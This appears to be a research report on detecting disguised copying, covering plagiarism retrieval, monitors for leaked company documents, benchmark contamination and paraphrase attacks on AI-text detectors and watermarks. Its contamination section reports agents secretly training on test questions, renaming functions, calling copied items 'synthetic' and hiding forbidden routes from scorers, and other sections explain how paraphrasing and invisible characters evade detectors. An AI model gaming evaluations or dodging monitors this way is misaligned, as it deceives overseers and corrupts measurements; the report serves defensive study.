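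JLP's system put 96% of the true sources among its first 100 results, so someone could find nearly all of them by checking a thousandth of the corpus. However, a system can miss sources and still get a middling nDCG score. One that ranked the most important of three sources first and missed the other two would score 0.73, and most teams' results included many such cases. Finding one source may be enough for a monitor that only needs to know that a document contains restricted material, but the gap is serious if the system finds a public paper and misses the restricted source.

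JLP and FosuAI both improved on the baselines by splitting up the suspicious paper. As a whole, a paper merged from three sources doesn't closely resemble any of them, but a single sentence often comes mainly from one source. JLP tried queries of up to ten sentences as well as the full document and found that single sentences worked best. It also tuned its settings on 200 practice papers it generated from the corpus. A company could tune its monitor in the same way by having a language model paraphrase some of the company's documents and checking how many the monitor finds.

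### Words that survive a paraphrase

BM25 beat Linq, which had been the best system a year earlier. Greiner-Petter and colleagues attribute this to scientific vocabulary. A model can rephrase "we demonstrate that" in many ways, but if it replaces "contextual vision transformer" with a description, readers may no longer know which method the paper is about. Such terms are also rare, so BM25 weights them heavily. In a corpus of 100,000 papers, a word that occurs in 20 of them has a weight of 8.5, compared with 0.7 for a word that occurs in half of them. A paper of several thousand words contains many such terms, and a few together can identify a source.

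Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes a case in which researchers traced rewritten papers to their sources by hand. The data scientist Elle O'Brien came across what looked like a rewritten version of her own preprint, under the names of six authors who did not exist. Her co-author Grischa Liebel looked at 15 fake papers on the preprint server SSRN that all cited the same conference paper. He picked out terms that a language model would be unlikely to change, searched for them on Google Scholar, and quickly found the original papers. SSRN has since removed all 15 fakes.

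Matching numbers alone reached an nDCG@10 of only 0.184, even though language models rarely change numbers when paraphrasing. One likely reason is that most numbers, such as years and round percentages, occur in thousands of papers. The merged papers may also have left out many of the numbers in their sources. Numbers would be more useful to a monitor that looks only for unusual ones, such as an unannounced revenue figure to the nearest dollar.

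Two-thirds of PAN's generated papers drew on physics, and physics papers contain more fixed terms than ordinary business prose. A confidential memo may still include project code names, part numbers and customer names, which would be good search terms if the agent keeps them. PAN never prompted a model to avoid technical terms, so its results don't show what would happen if an agent deliberately replaced them.

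### How the test papers were chosen

The 2026 results are probably better than a monitor would get in practice, because the organisers chose papers whose sources a system could plausibly find, while someone hiding a copy would favour text that is hard to trace. The organisers started with 898 usable papers and dropped the shortest. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the rest on criteria such as how many searchable clues each contained and whether traces of more than one source were visible. GPT-5.4 selected the final 50 papers per model.

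Greiner-Petter and colleagues also made a second set of 543 test papers without this filter. They gave one model, GPT-OSS, three papers in a single prompt and asked for a new paper based on all three. Many systems had a higher nDCG@10 on this set than on the filtered one. A combination of BM25 and embeddings rose from 0.585 to 0.690, although plain BM25 fell from 0.553 to 0.477.

The average doesn't show that the spread between easy and hard papers was wider in the unfiltered set. More papers there got low scores from every system, and a true source came first less often. The organisers measured the latter by averaging one divided by the rank of the first true source over all papers, so 1 means a true source always came first. The figure fell from 0.832 to 0.570 for plain BM25 and from 0.876 to 0.767 for the combined system. The two sets aren't strictly comparable, because GPT-OSS's papers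 were among the easier ones in the filtered set too, and the scoring gave all three sources equal weight. JLP did not submit its code, so nobody has run the best system on the unfiltered papers.

Some of the papers that were hard to trace may not be copies. In the filtered set, one generated paper on digital health and mental well-being was supposedly based on papers about turning stories into videos and about vision transformers. No system found these sources, and the organisers saw no obvious connection to them when they read the generated paper.

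Neither set contains papers without plagiarism. Participants in PAN's *Generative Plagiarism Detection 2026* were told that every suspicious document had at least two sources in the collection, so their systems only had to rank candidates and never had to decide that a document had no source. A search ranks some candidate first even for such a document. The competition therefore doesn't measure a false-positive rate, and a monitor needs a further test to decide whether the top candidate is the source.

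### Testing whether a source helps to predict the text

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Representational Similarity*, propose such a test. They give a language model the suspicious text P and measure how well it predicts each word from the words before it. They then put the candidate source S in front and measure again. If P came from S, the source should make it easier to predict. The gain is the difference between the two results:

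gain = ln p(P given S) − ln p(P)

This is the sum of the gains for the individual words. For example, the rewritten Leeds memo contains the phrase "ends in mid-March". After "mid-", the model might assign each month a probability of 1/12. With the original in its context, it might assign March 90%, a gain of ln(0.9 × 12), or 2.4. A word like "the" is about as predictable with the original as without it, so its gain is close to zero. The method averages the gains either over all words or, so that a few copied sentences in a long document still show up, over only the words with the largest gains.

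To check that the gain comes from copied content, Guo and colleagues took 300 pairs from PAN 2025 and replaced more and more of the copied material in the source with unrelated news text. The gain for the copied passages fell steadily, while the gain for the new passages stayed near zero. On the 2026 retrieval task, they used the method to rerank the 1,000 best candidates from a faster search and reached an nDCG@10 of 0.83, slightly better than JLP.

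They also tested whether the method can tell if a pair of papers involves copying. On pairs based on the PAN 2025 data, it achieved a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.97. But about 70% of those pairs involved copying. If the test portion had the same mix, the method flagged around 20% of the pairs without copying. If only 1% of pairs involved copying, as in the earlier example of a monitor's workload, precision would drop to about 5%.

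The false-positive rate was much lower on news. A version of the method calibrated for the purpose flagged only 0.125% of pairs of articles about the same event. This is encouraging, because these articles share names, dates and figures. But the test contained no copies, so it doesn't show how many the calibrated version would catch. The rate is also per pair, so a monitor that compared each outgoing document with 100 candidates, with the same rate for each, would raise a false alarm on about 12% of innocent documents.

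The gain is better evidence of copying than similarity is, but it doesn't establish provenance, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a local newspaper learned of the Leeds closure from a union official. The company's memo would make the newspaper's article easier to predict, even though the reporter had never seen the memo.

### Copied ideas

A rewrite can also keep only the ideas of the original. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, studied this in research proposals and papers written by AI. Earlier studies had asked experts to judge how new such ideas were, and in one, they rated AI-written proposals as more novel than human ones. Gupta and Pruthi instead gave 13 experts a total of 50 documents and told them to presume plagiarism and look for the source. An AI research agent had written 36 of the documents for the study, as proposals on 12 topics, and the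 other 14 were examples that earlier studies had presented.

The experts judged that 24% of the documents matched an existing method step by step or borrowed heavily from existing work, and the source papers' authors confirmed these cases. The figure is 36% if cases the researchers could not confirm are included. Gupta and Pruthi report that another 32% partly overlapped with earlier work. None of the copied documents acknowledged its source, and the research agents' own plagiarism checks had passed them. The main agent was told not to copy or build on the papers it retrieved, so this may be another case of disguised copying that nobody intended.

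The study's peer reviewers objected that it had no human-written papers for comparison and that experts who presume plagiarism may see it where there is none. They also objected that each expert chose three proposals out of five and that most of the documents came from a single agent. Another weakness, according to the authors' reply, is that Gupta, who counts as one of the 13 experts, had assessed 10 of the published examples himself and found substantial overlap in 6. If all 6 remained in the final count of 12, the rate among the other 40 documents was 15%.

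Gupta and Pruthi defended the instruction by comparing it to a search for bugs. Someone who expects to find bugs finds more of them, and others can then check each one. In place of a control group, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet search the peer reviews of 990 human-written papers for complaints of plagiarism. The rate of complaints was between 0.8% and 6.3%, depending on the conference. This comparison favours the human authors, because the study's experts presumed plagiarism and often spent more than an hour on one document, while ordinary reviewers don't presume it. Sakana AI, which developed one of the research systems, replied that many of the overlaps were missing citations of a kind that human authors also leave out.

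The objections affect the 24% figure more than they affect the finding on detection. To test detection, Gupta and Pruthi ran a controlled experiment with 480 proposals. An agent based on GPT-4o wrote each one by disguising the idea of a single paper, so there was no doubt about the source. They then tried language models (with and without a search of the Semantic Scholar database), the literature search system OpenScholar, and the commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin. None was accurate enough to rely on unless the researchers gave the model the source paper, because finding the source was harder than judging whether a proposal had copied it.

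A clean report from a plagiarism checker is therefore weak evidence that a paper's ideas are original. *AgentRxiv* (2025) describes a system through which AI research agents share their papers. In response to the worry Gupta and Pruthi had raised, it reports that three plagiarism detectors found nothing in the abstracts of the system's best papers. But those detectors would probably also have passed many of the 480 disguised proposals.

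Mossel (2026) points out in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* that tracing is also difficult because the source may be in a model's training data. The major commercial developers don't publish that data or let anyone search it, so an outsider can't tell whether a model worked out an idea or repeated it from that data. Even if outsiders could search the data, they could miss an idea that the source expressed in another language or in different terms.

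### What a company's monitor could trace

A company can index everything it wants to protect, which gives it one advantage over a journal editor. If an agent paraphrases a long report section by section, the company should be able to use this index to trace the result to its source, for the same reasons that the papers in PAN's tests were traceable. Developers who check training data for disguised test questions have a similar search problem, but with much shorter texts.

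If the session record shows that the agent opened 12 files before writing a document, the monitor can skip the search and compare the document with those 12. Gupta and Pruthi's experiment suggests that a language model judges much better when given the source. Making fewer comparisons also reduces false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 0.125% per pair, 12 comparisons would flag about 1.5% of innocent documents, compared with 12% for 100 candidates.

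Summaries are harder to trace because they leave out most of the rare words and details that identify a source. A single fact is the hardest leak to trace. Finding the paper behind one scientific claim is a research task of its own, and *Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026* (Schreieder, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) adds a verification step to rerank the candidates. But such a claim at least states what the paper found. Suppose an agent that has read the Leeds memo advises a supplier not to sign a contract with the plant lasting beyond February. The message reveals the closure, yet it shares only the plant's name with the memo, and that name also appears in 99 other memos.

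## Test questions that agents disguised as new data

Developers measure language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A model trained on those questions can score well by remembering the answers, so its score shows little about how it would do on new questions. Researchers call this contamination. The test questions are therefore restricted material for an agent training a model. The agent may read them and use them to measure progress, but may not put them into the training data.

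### The rule and the violations

Rank and colleagues built PostTrainBench to measure how well agents do this work. Each agent received a small base model (a language model not yet trained to follow instructions), one benchmark, internet access and ten hours on a powerful graphics processor. It had to raise the model's score on that benchmark by any method of training. Four base models and seven benchmarks made 28 combinations, and the leading agents attempted each one three times.

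The instructions barred agents from training on the benchmark's questions or answers, changing the scoring program, or starting from any model other than the one they had received. To enforce this, the researchers used a judge, another agent running on GPT-5.1 Codex, which read the code from each run and looked for benchmark data in the training. Similar datasets were acceptable if they did not overlap with the benchmark, but the judge's instructions listed unclear cases as violations. A flagged run got the score of the untrained model.

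In an extended round of testing, the judge raised 23 contamination flags against five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent overall, received 12 of them in 84 runs, including 8 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, but the evidence is thin because the second-best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, received no flags.

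Most often, the agent loaded the benchmark and trained on it directly. In other cases, agents wrote test questions into the scripts that prepared the training data and called the questions synthetic, meaning generated by a model. Opus 4.6 once also renamed the functions in the questions but changed nothing else.

Some agents looked at which questions the model got wrong, or at the grading criteria, and wrote training examples to match without copying any questions. Whether this breaks the rule is debatable, since the judge's instructions let agents look at the questions. Opus 4.6 also used a public dataset that contained problems derived from HumanEval, which an agent could do unknowingly.

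Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may have produced both false positives and false negatives, but they report no error rate for it. Some of the flagged scripts were easy to catch because their comments described the examples as exact test questions. An agent that rephrased the questions and left no such comment would have been harder to catch, so the 23 flags may not include the best-disguised test questions.

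### What the agents knew

All of the agents mentioned the rule in their reasoning, so they had read it. But an agent can lose track of a rule during a long task. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, for example, was under a separate ban on using OpenAI's models to generate training data. It noted the ban after two and a half hours and broke it after about seven, without mentioning it again. Rank and colleagues suspect that the ban was no longer in the text the model could see. The same agent often trained on the test questions of BFCL, a benchmark for calling software functions, apparently because the public copy labels them "train".

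The new function names are the best evidence of an attempt to hide copying, which is how Rank and colleagues interpret them. But programmers also rename functions to add variety to training data, and an agent that wanted to deceive a reader of its code would be unlikely to label examples as exact test questions. The agent may have used "synthetic" as a lie or as a loose description of examples it had typed out itself. The study shows that agents broke a rule they had read and that at least one made the copied questions harder to recognise, but it doesn't show whom, if anyone, they meant to deceive.

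Other experiments also suggest that agents often know when they are taking a shortcut. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents prediction tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the public test score but was useless on hidden data. Judges classified 57% of the runs as cheating. Six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem in at least 88% of their runs that two judges both classified as cheating. DeepSeek V4 Pro usually described the shortcut as a successful strategy, which suggests it was pursuing the score openly.

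In *BAITBENCH*, an explicit rule against such shortcuts lowered the rate of cheating only from 60% to 54%. A single added sentence stopped the cheating altogether in Ozer and Nti's experiments, but that sentence told the agents which of two conflicting instructions to follow. The agents in *BAITBENCH* could still score higher by breaking the rule.

An August 2026 report by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, gives clearer evidence of concealment. According to the report, agents that had got answers by a forbidden route tried to hide this from an automatic scorer, though they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

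### Why word overlap misses rephrased questions

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for runs of words that also occur in a benchmark. GPT-3's developers, for example, searched for runs of 13 words. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed that such a search misses rephrased questions. In one of their examples, "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" becomes "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day", and the rest of the question is reworded similarly. The two full versions share no run longer than four words, but the numbers and the answer are the same.

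Yang and colleagues then trained models on rephrased versions of whole benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

Training Llama on Chinese translations of the MMLU questions also raised its score on the English originals, to 80.9%. These are extreme cases, because the models went through the questions 16 times. In an ordinary training run, a few test questions among millions of other examples would raise the score by much less.

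As a remedy, Yang and colleagues used embeddings to find the training examples most similar to each test question, then had GPT-4 judge each pair. They found rephrased versions of 12.8% of HumanEval's problems in CodeAlpaca, a training set that GPT-3.5 had generated. Presumably nobody asked GPT-3.5 to copy them, so a model can reproduce test questions as synthetic data without anyone intending it.

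Some developers still rely on word overlap. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes a search for matching runs of eight tokens, which are words or parts of words. About 87% of the 197,149 matches the developers removed were near-exact copies. The search could find only copies that kept eight tokens in a row, so this figure doesn't show that rephrased questions were rare in the data.

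### The Nemotron 3.5 pipeline

NVIDIA extended Yang and colleagues' approach to clean the data for its Nemotron 3.5 models. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a four-stage pipeline.

The first stage reduces each training sample to its problem statement and removes stock phrases that recur throughout a dataset, which would otherwise cause false matches.

The second stage compares the sample with every benchmark question in two ways. Verbatim overlap is the share of the question's runs of 8 or 13 words that also occur in the sample. Small changes can lower it sharply, because one new word breaks every run that contains it. For example, a 20-word question has 13 runs of 8 words. Changing the tenth word breaks 8 of them, so the overlap falls from 100% to 38%. Changing the seventh and fourteenth words instead breaks all 13.

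Semantic overlap compares embeddings. The pipeline cuts both texts into overlapping pieces of 512 bytes, or roughly 80 English words, and takes the highest similarity between any two pieces, so a test question still stands out when it is buried in a long text. For each benchmark question, the pipeline shortlists the 20 samples with the best combined score and the top two on each measure. It then drops any pair with both a semantic overlap below 0.75 and a verbatim overlap below 0.5.

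In the third stage, a language model judges the remaining pairs. NVIDIA used Claude Opus 4.6, the same model that received most of the flags in PostTrainBench. The judge gives each pair one of six labels and rates from 0 to 4 how unfair an advantage the sample would give. Suppose a benchmark asks how many eggs a baker needs for 14 cakes with 3 eggs in each. The labels might apply as follows:

| Label | Training sample | Counts as contamination |
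|---|---|---|
| Direct copy | The same question, word for word | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Each cake takes three eggs. How many go into fourteen cakes? | Yes |
| Answer leakage | Eggs come in boxes of 6. How many boxes does a baker need for 14 cakes with 3 eggs in each? | Yes |
| Method leakage | A florist puts 5 roses in a bouquet. How many roses make 20 bouquets? | Yes |
| Style overlap | A baker sells a cake for $12 and spends $7 on ingredients. What is the profit? | No |
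| No contamination | What is the capital of Peru? | No |

In the last stage, the pipeline removes a sample if its label counts as contamination and its rating is at least 3. The rating matters most for method leakage, since many harmless problems involve multiplication.

The pipeline removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the data it checked. These samples matched 1,808 questions from 22 of the 30 benchmarks. Some were mathematics problems translated into Chinese, and others asked for a number derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. A search for verbatim overlap would have missed most of these.

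### How many altered questions it finds

To test the pipeline, NVIDIA altered every question in two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). It used 13 kinds of alteration at four strengths, producing 14,063 altered questions. It mixed these with 12,763 uncopied questions from other benchmarks in the same fields.

With thresholds high enough to avoid all false positives, verbatim overlap alone found about a quarter of the altered questions and semantic overlap about half. The judge found 87.5% of those from Terminal-Bench and 79.1% of those from GPQA, with one false positive. Recall depended heavily on the kind of alteration. These figures count a question as found if any of the three methods caught it:

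| Alteration | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact copy) | 100% | 100% |
| Burying the question among others | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrasing | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translating | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| Keeping only the middle | 82.6% | 63.1% |
| Making the problem more abstract | 73.6% | 65.0% |
| Deleting words | 67.1% | 55.3% |

Most of the misses were among the most heavily altered questions, which often could no longer be traced to their source. If so many words have been removed that nobody can recognise a question, a model probably can't learn the answer from it, so failing to detect it does little harm. Abstraction is more worrying because a generalised problem can still teach a model the method.

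The false-positive rate was very low, but the pipeline checks a lot of data. If 20,671 samples are 0.09% of the total, the total was about 23 million. One false positive per 12,763 samples would then mean about 1,800 wrong removals. The true number could be lower, because NVIDIA chose innocent questions that were hard to tell from the real ones. It could also be higher, because each training sample was checked against 30 benchmarks instead of one.

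Recall may be lower in practice. A copy has to reach the shortlist before the judge sees it, and in the full data it competes with millions of other samples. NVIDIA also chose the alterations in advance, so the test doesn't show how well the pipeline would catch an agent that adjusts its rewrites until they pass. NVIDIA plans to release the pipeline, and such an agent could then test its rewrites on it.

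### Questions of the same kind

The stronger the alteration, the less clear it is whether the result is still a copy. Mehta (2026), in *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity*, separates four levels of contamination: exact copies, paraphrases, new questions of the same kind, and examples that follow the same steps of reasoning. The third is what Mehta calls semantic contamination. The experiments used 450 benchmark questions, with these F1 scores:

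| Method | Exact copies | Paraphrases | Same kind of question | Same reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.49 | |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.55 | |
| Mehta's combined method | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

Mehta's method also checks, for example, whether samples cluster unusually close to the benchmark questions and whether written solutions follow similar steps. The results come from a small test on deliberately created contamination. The benchmark-by-benchmark comparison also lists 0.49 as the best earlier result for the third level, although the main results include 0.55.

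The problem of independent work comes up again at the third level, where samples cover the benchmark's topics but don't reword any of its questions. A teacher who had never seen the benchmark could have written them. NVIDIA's judge would probably label many of them as style overlap and keep them. Mehta's 0.76 therefore measures agreement with a broader definition of contamination, and the method may be no better than NVIDIA's at finding copies.

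Mehta also describes a check that doesn't require the training data. It compares a model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on paraphrases, because a large drop suggests that the model has memorised the wording. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 82% to 64%. But this check might miss a model trained on disguised questions. Yang and colleagues' models were trained only on rephrased questions and still did very well on the originals, so their scores might hardly differ between the two versions.

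### Why this search favours the monitor

NVIDIA's pipeline matched 1,808 questions, or 6% of the total, so the 30 benchmarks contain about 30,000 questions. A monitor can index this small, fixed set once, but a company's restricted material may include millions of files that change every day. The monitor can also search the complete training data before training begins, whereas a check on outgoing messages may have only seconds.

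The monitor also doesn't have to establish where a sample came from. A training sample that matches a test question by chance gives the model the same unfair advantage as a copied one, so the developer should remove it in both cases. If the monitor flags a sample by mistake, the developer loses one sample out of millions, whereas wrongly flagging a program or memo as stolen may block legitimate work or lead to a false accusation.

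Training on a disguised test question must also still help the model answer the original, which limits how much an agent can alter the question. The copied HumanEval questions had new function names but kept their original logic, descriptions and tests, so a search like NVIDIA's would probably have found them.

Such a search would be less likely to catch the agents that studied the grading criteria and wrote matching examples, because their data contained no copied questions. The judge in PostTrainBench caught this by reading the code they left behind. That works only if the code is a complete account of what the agent did, so a monitor would do better with a record the agent cannot edit.

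## Paraphrase attacks on detectors of AI-written text

A detector of AI-written text usually has only the text itself to examine, whereas developers who search training data for disguised test questions can compare the data with the benchmark. People who pass off AI-written essays or news articles as their own have a reason to paraphrase them first. Since 2023, researchers have measured how paraphrasing affects detection.

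### Classifiers and predictability scores

A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to tell AI-written text from human text. OpenAI withdrew its classifier in 2023 because of low accuracy (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026, *Watermarks Without Verification*).

Other detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and AI-written text contains more of the words that models consider likely. The simplest score is the average logarithm of these probabilities over the T words of a text:

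score = (1/T) × Σ ln p(word given the words before it)

If four words in a row have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, the score, which is their average log-probability, is −0.80. If the writer replaces the last word with one that has a probability of 0.01, the score drops to −1.73 and the text looks more human.

DetectGPT (2023) changes a few words in a text and measures how much less probable the text becomes under a language model. The drop is usually larger for AI-written text because the model had already picked likely words. Fast-DetectGPT gets a similar measure from a single pass through the model, and Binoculars compares the predictions of two models.

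### The green-list test

A watermark doesn't rely on differences between human and AI writing, because the provider of the model adds the pattern on purpose. *BiMark* (2025) describes a pioneering scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Before the model picks each token, a secret key splits the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, and the model favours green tokens. Someone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens in a text. The test is:

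z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here *g* is the number of green tokens among T tokens, and γ is the share expected to be green by chance. The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond those expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation.

With T = 200 and γ = 0.5, an unmarked text should have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.1. A marked text with 140 green tokens has z = 40/7.1, or 5.7. Only about one unmarked text in 130 million would score that high. If another model then paraphrases the marked text and leaves 110 green tokens, z falls to 1.4, which roughly one unmarked text in twelve would reach.

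z falls because the paraphrasing model doesn't have the key, so about half of its words are green by chance. But some of the pattern remains and would be detectable in a longer text. If 55% of the tokens are green, as in this paraphrase, then z = 0.1 × √T, so a 3,200-token report paraphrased in the same way would again have a z of 5.7.

The false-positive rate is also harder to control than the formula suggests. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that at three thresholds the test wrongly flagged 56, 34 and 12 of 500 texts, more than the theory allows in each case. The paper attributes the excess to the normal approximation behind the z-score. Repetition may also contribute, because the test treats tokens as independent even though a repeated phrase adds the same green tokens again. Setting the threshold using real unmarked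 texts is safer than calculating it from a formula.

### Watermarks in Gemini and Claude

Google has used a watermark called SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024. To choose each word, it draws several candidates from the model's usual probabilities, gives each a number based on a key and the preceding words, and runs a knockout tournament that favours higher numbers. A detector with the key averages the numbers over the whole text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), new Claude models use a version of the same method to comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the coding agent Claude Code among the products covered, so the watermark also applies to agents' work.

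Nobody outside Anthropic knows its exact settings, so Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 39% of watermarked prose samples at 200 tokens and 56–59% at 400. On code, the AUC was 0.55 for one model and 0.57 for the other, barely above chance. A model has few choices of wording when it writes code, and between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. Most of the code samples were also short. A detector would therefore find very little evidence of a watermark in a function like `surcharge`.

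Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to detect Claude's watermark without the key. The model had to write a long number and then choose one of four words, thousands of times, to test whether its choice shifted with the last digit. The choice shifted on Claude Fable 5.1, but hardly at all on two Claude models that Anthropic listed as unmarked at the time. However, Fable refused 44% of the requests, more often for some digits than others, and an open model without a watermark showed an equally large shift, so the planned verdict was inconclusive. When Anthropic later listed the other two Claude models as marked, one of them began to show the same shift, which makes a watermark the more likely explanation.

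Anthropic explains that light editing probably leaves some of Claude's watermark, while a complete rewrite removes it. In disguised copying, however, the agent does the rewriting. If Claude paraphrased the Leeds memo, it would choose every word of the new version, so the paraphrase would carry a watermark, just as a translation by Claude does. Removing it would require another model or a person. Even if the watermark survived, it wouldn't identify the user or distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited.

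### The 2023 paraphrase attacks

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, built a paraphrasing model called DIPPER. They trained it on pairs of paragraphs from different English translations of the same novels. A user can set how many words it changes and how much it reorders the text. The researchers ran it once on passages of 300 tokens and measured how many each detector still caught at a false-positive rate of 1%. These are the results for text by GPT-2 XL:

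| Detector | Not paraphrased | Lightly paraphrased | Heavily paraphrased and reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list watermark | 100% | 97.1% | 57.2% |
| DetectGPT | 70.3% | 28.7% | 4.6% |
| OpenAI's classifier | 21.6% | 19.2% | 14.8% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 13.9% | 9.1% | 1.2% |

The watermark withstood paraphrasing best. The other detectors performed poorly even on unparaphrased text, especially text from larger models. DetectGPT detected only 14.3% of the unparaphrased text from OPT-13B, a model about nine times the size of GPT-2 XL.

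In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) defeated a range of detectors by paraphrasing texts several times in a row, with a slight loss in quality. They also showed the reverse attack, which they call spoofing, in which an attacker composes text that detectors wrongly attribute to an AI, for example to embarrass the model's developer. The paper also sets out a theoretical bound on the performance of such detectors.

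### Searching a store of past outputs

Krishna and colleagues proposed a defence in which the company that runs a model stores everything the model writes. To check a suspicious text, the company searches the store for the most similar entry and flags the text if the similarity exceeds a threshold. This method doesn't depend on statistical patterns in the text. Paraphrasing keeps the meaning, so a paraphrased text should still match the stored original.

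The search used either embeddings or BM25, a word-based ranking formula, and BM25 did better. With a store of a few thousand answers, it caught 96–98% of the most heavily paraphrased texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. As the store grew from 1 million to 15 million texts, accidental matches became more likely, and detection fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for passages based on books and from 90.0% to 80.4% for passages based on Wikipedia. Text length mattered more than store size. BM25 caught less than a quarter of paraphrased texts cut to 20 tokens, and its results levelled off only at about 50 tokens. The Leeds memo, with 31 words, would fall between those lengths.

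Sadasivan and colleagues found that repeated paraphrasing can defeat this defence too. The defence also requires a provider to store every user's output, which is a privacy risk, and it can't cover open models that people run on their own computers.

A company that runs its own agents has fewer of these problems, because it may log their outgoing text anyway. If a paraphrased version of a confidential report appears on a public website, the company could search the log for the version its agent wrote. Unlike a watermark, a match would identify the session, and the session record would show which files the agent had opened. The search would miss anything the agent sent through a channel the company doesn't log.

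### Altering the human texts as well

Most tests of these detectors alter only the AI-written texts and compare them with untouched human ones. But people also run their own writing through grammar checkers and paraphrasing tools. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, therefore made the same changes to both. From RAID, a public collection of human and AI-written texts, they took 1,440 human and 720 AI-written documents and altered each in eleven ways:

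- paraphrasing with DIPPER
- replacing words with synonyms
- swapping letters for look-alikes from other alphabets
- inserting invisible characters
- adding spaces
- changing capital letters
- adding paragraph breaks
- deleting articles
- switching between British and American spelling
- misspelling words
- changing numbers

They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of one half of the unaltered human texts, confirmed the rate on the other half, and then left the threshold alone. The results for paraphrasing were:

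| Detector | AUC before | AUC after | AI texts caught before | AI texts caught after | Paraphrased human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.854 | 0.935 | 74% | 68% | 14% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo | 0.828 | 0.913 | 69% | 59% | 20% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2 XL | 0.763 | 0.907 | 58% | 53% | 15% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2 | 0.725 | 0.849 | 38% | 26% | 7% |
| Lastde (predictability) | 0.840 | 0.814 | 41% | 18% | 1% |
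| Average log probability | 0.752 | 0.693 | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Average rank of each word | 0.771 | 0.708 | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| RADAR (classifier) | 0.874 | 0.857 | 24% | 21% | 3% |
| RoBERTa (classifier) | 0.724 | 0.814 | 23% | 19% | 7% |

The AUC columns compare AI texts with unaltered human texts, as most earlier studies did. Paraphrasing raised the AUC of five of the nine detectors, but all nine caught fewer AI texts.

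Paraphrasing can raise a detector's AUC while lowering the share of AI texts it catches, because it makes the scores of AI texts more alike. Suppose human texts score evenly between 0 and 100, with the threshold at 99. Seven of ten AI texts score above 100 and three score 20, so the detector catches 70%, and the AUC is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.76. Paraphrasing then leaves six texts above 100 and puts the other four at 80. The AUC rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.92, because the three low-scoring texts now outscore most human texts. But those three are still below the threshold and a fourth has dropped below it, so the detector catches only 60%.

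The higher AUC was also partly misleading, because DIPPER leaves its own patterns in any text it paraphrases and so made human texts look AI-written too. When Shill and Nandi compared paraphrased AI texts with paraphrased human texts, the AUC for Binoculars was 0.81, lower than for the original texts. They repeated the study on a second collection, DetectRL, where five detectors caught more AI texts after paraphrasing and three caught fewer, so the drop in detection depends on the texts. Across both collections, AUC rose significantly for 31 of the 162 combinations of detector and alteration when only the AI texts were altered, and for none when the human texts were altered too.

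The worst false alarms came from invisible characters, which change what a detector processes but not what a reader sees. With these characters inserted, the detector based on average log probability flagged 98% of the human texts in RAID and all 1,440 in DetectRL, probably because the same character recurs throughout a text and makes it very predictable. When only the AI texts contained the characters, this detector's AUC rose from 0.752 to 0.996, which looks like near-perfect detection. When the human texts contained them too, the AUC was 0.576.

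Fast-DetectGPT flagged 2% of these human texts as AI-written when it ran on GPT-Neo and 99.9% when it ran on a pair of larger Falcon models, even though the Falcon version did better on unaltered text.

This problem is easy to fix. Stripping out the invisible characters brought the false-positive rate back down from 98% to 1%. A monitor of outgoing messages should also strip them before comparing texts, because they would break a search for matching words. Synonyms are harder to undo, because no program can tell which words the writer replaced. Changing about a fifth of the words cut the share of AI-written text that Binoculars caught from 74% to 30%, while the false-positive rate on human text hardly changed.

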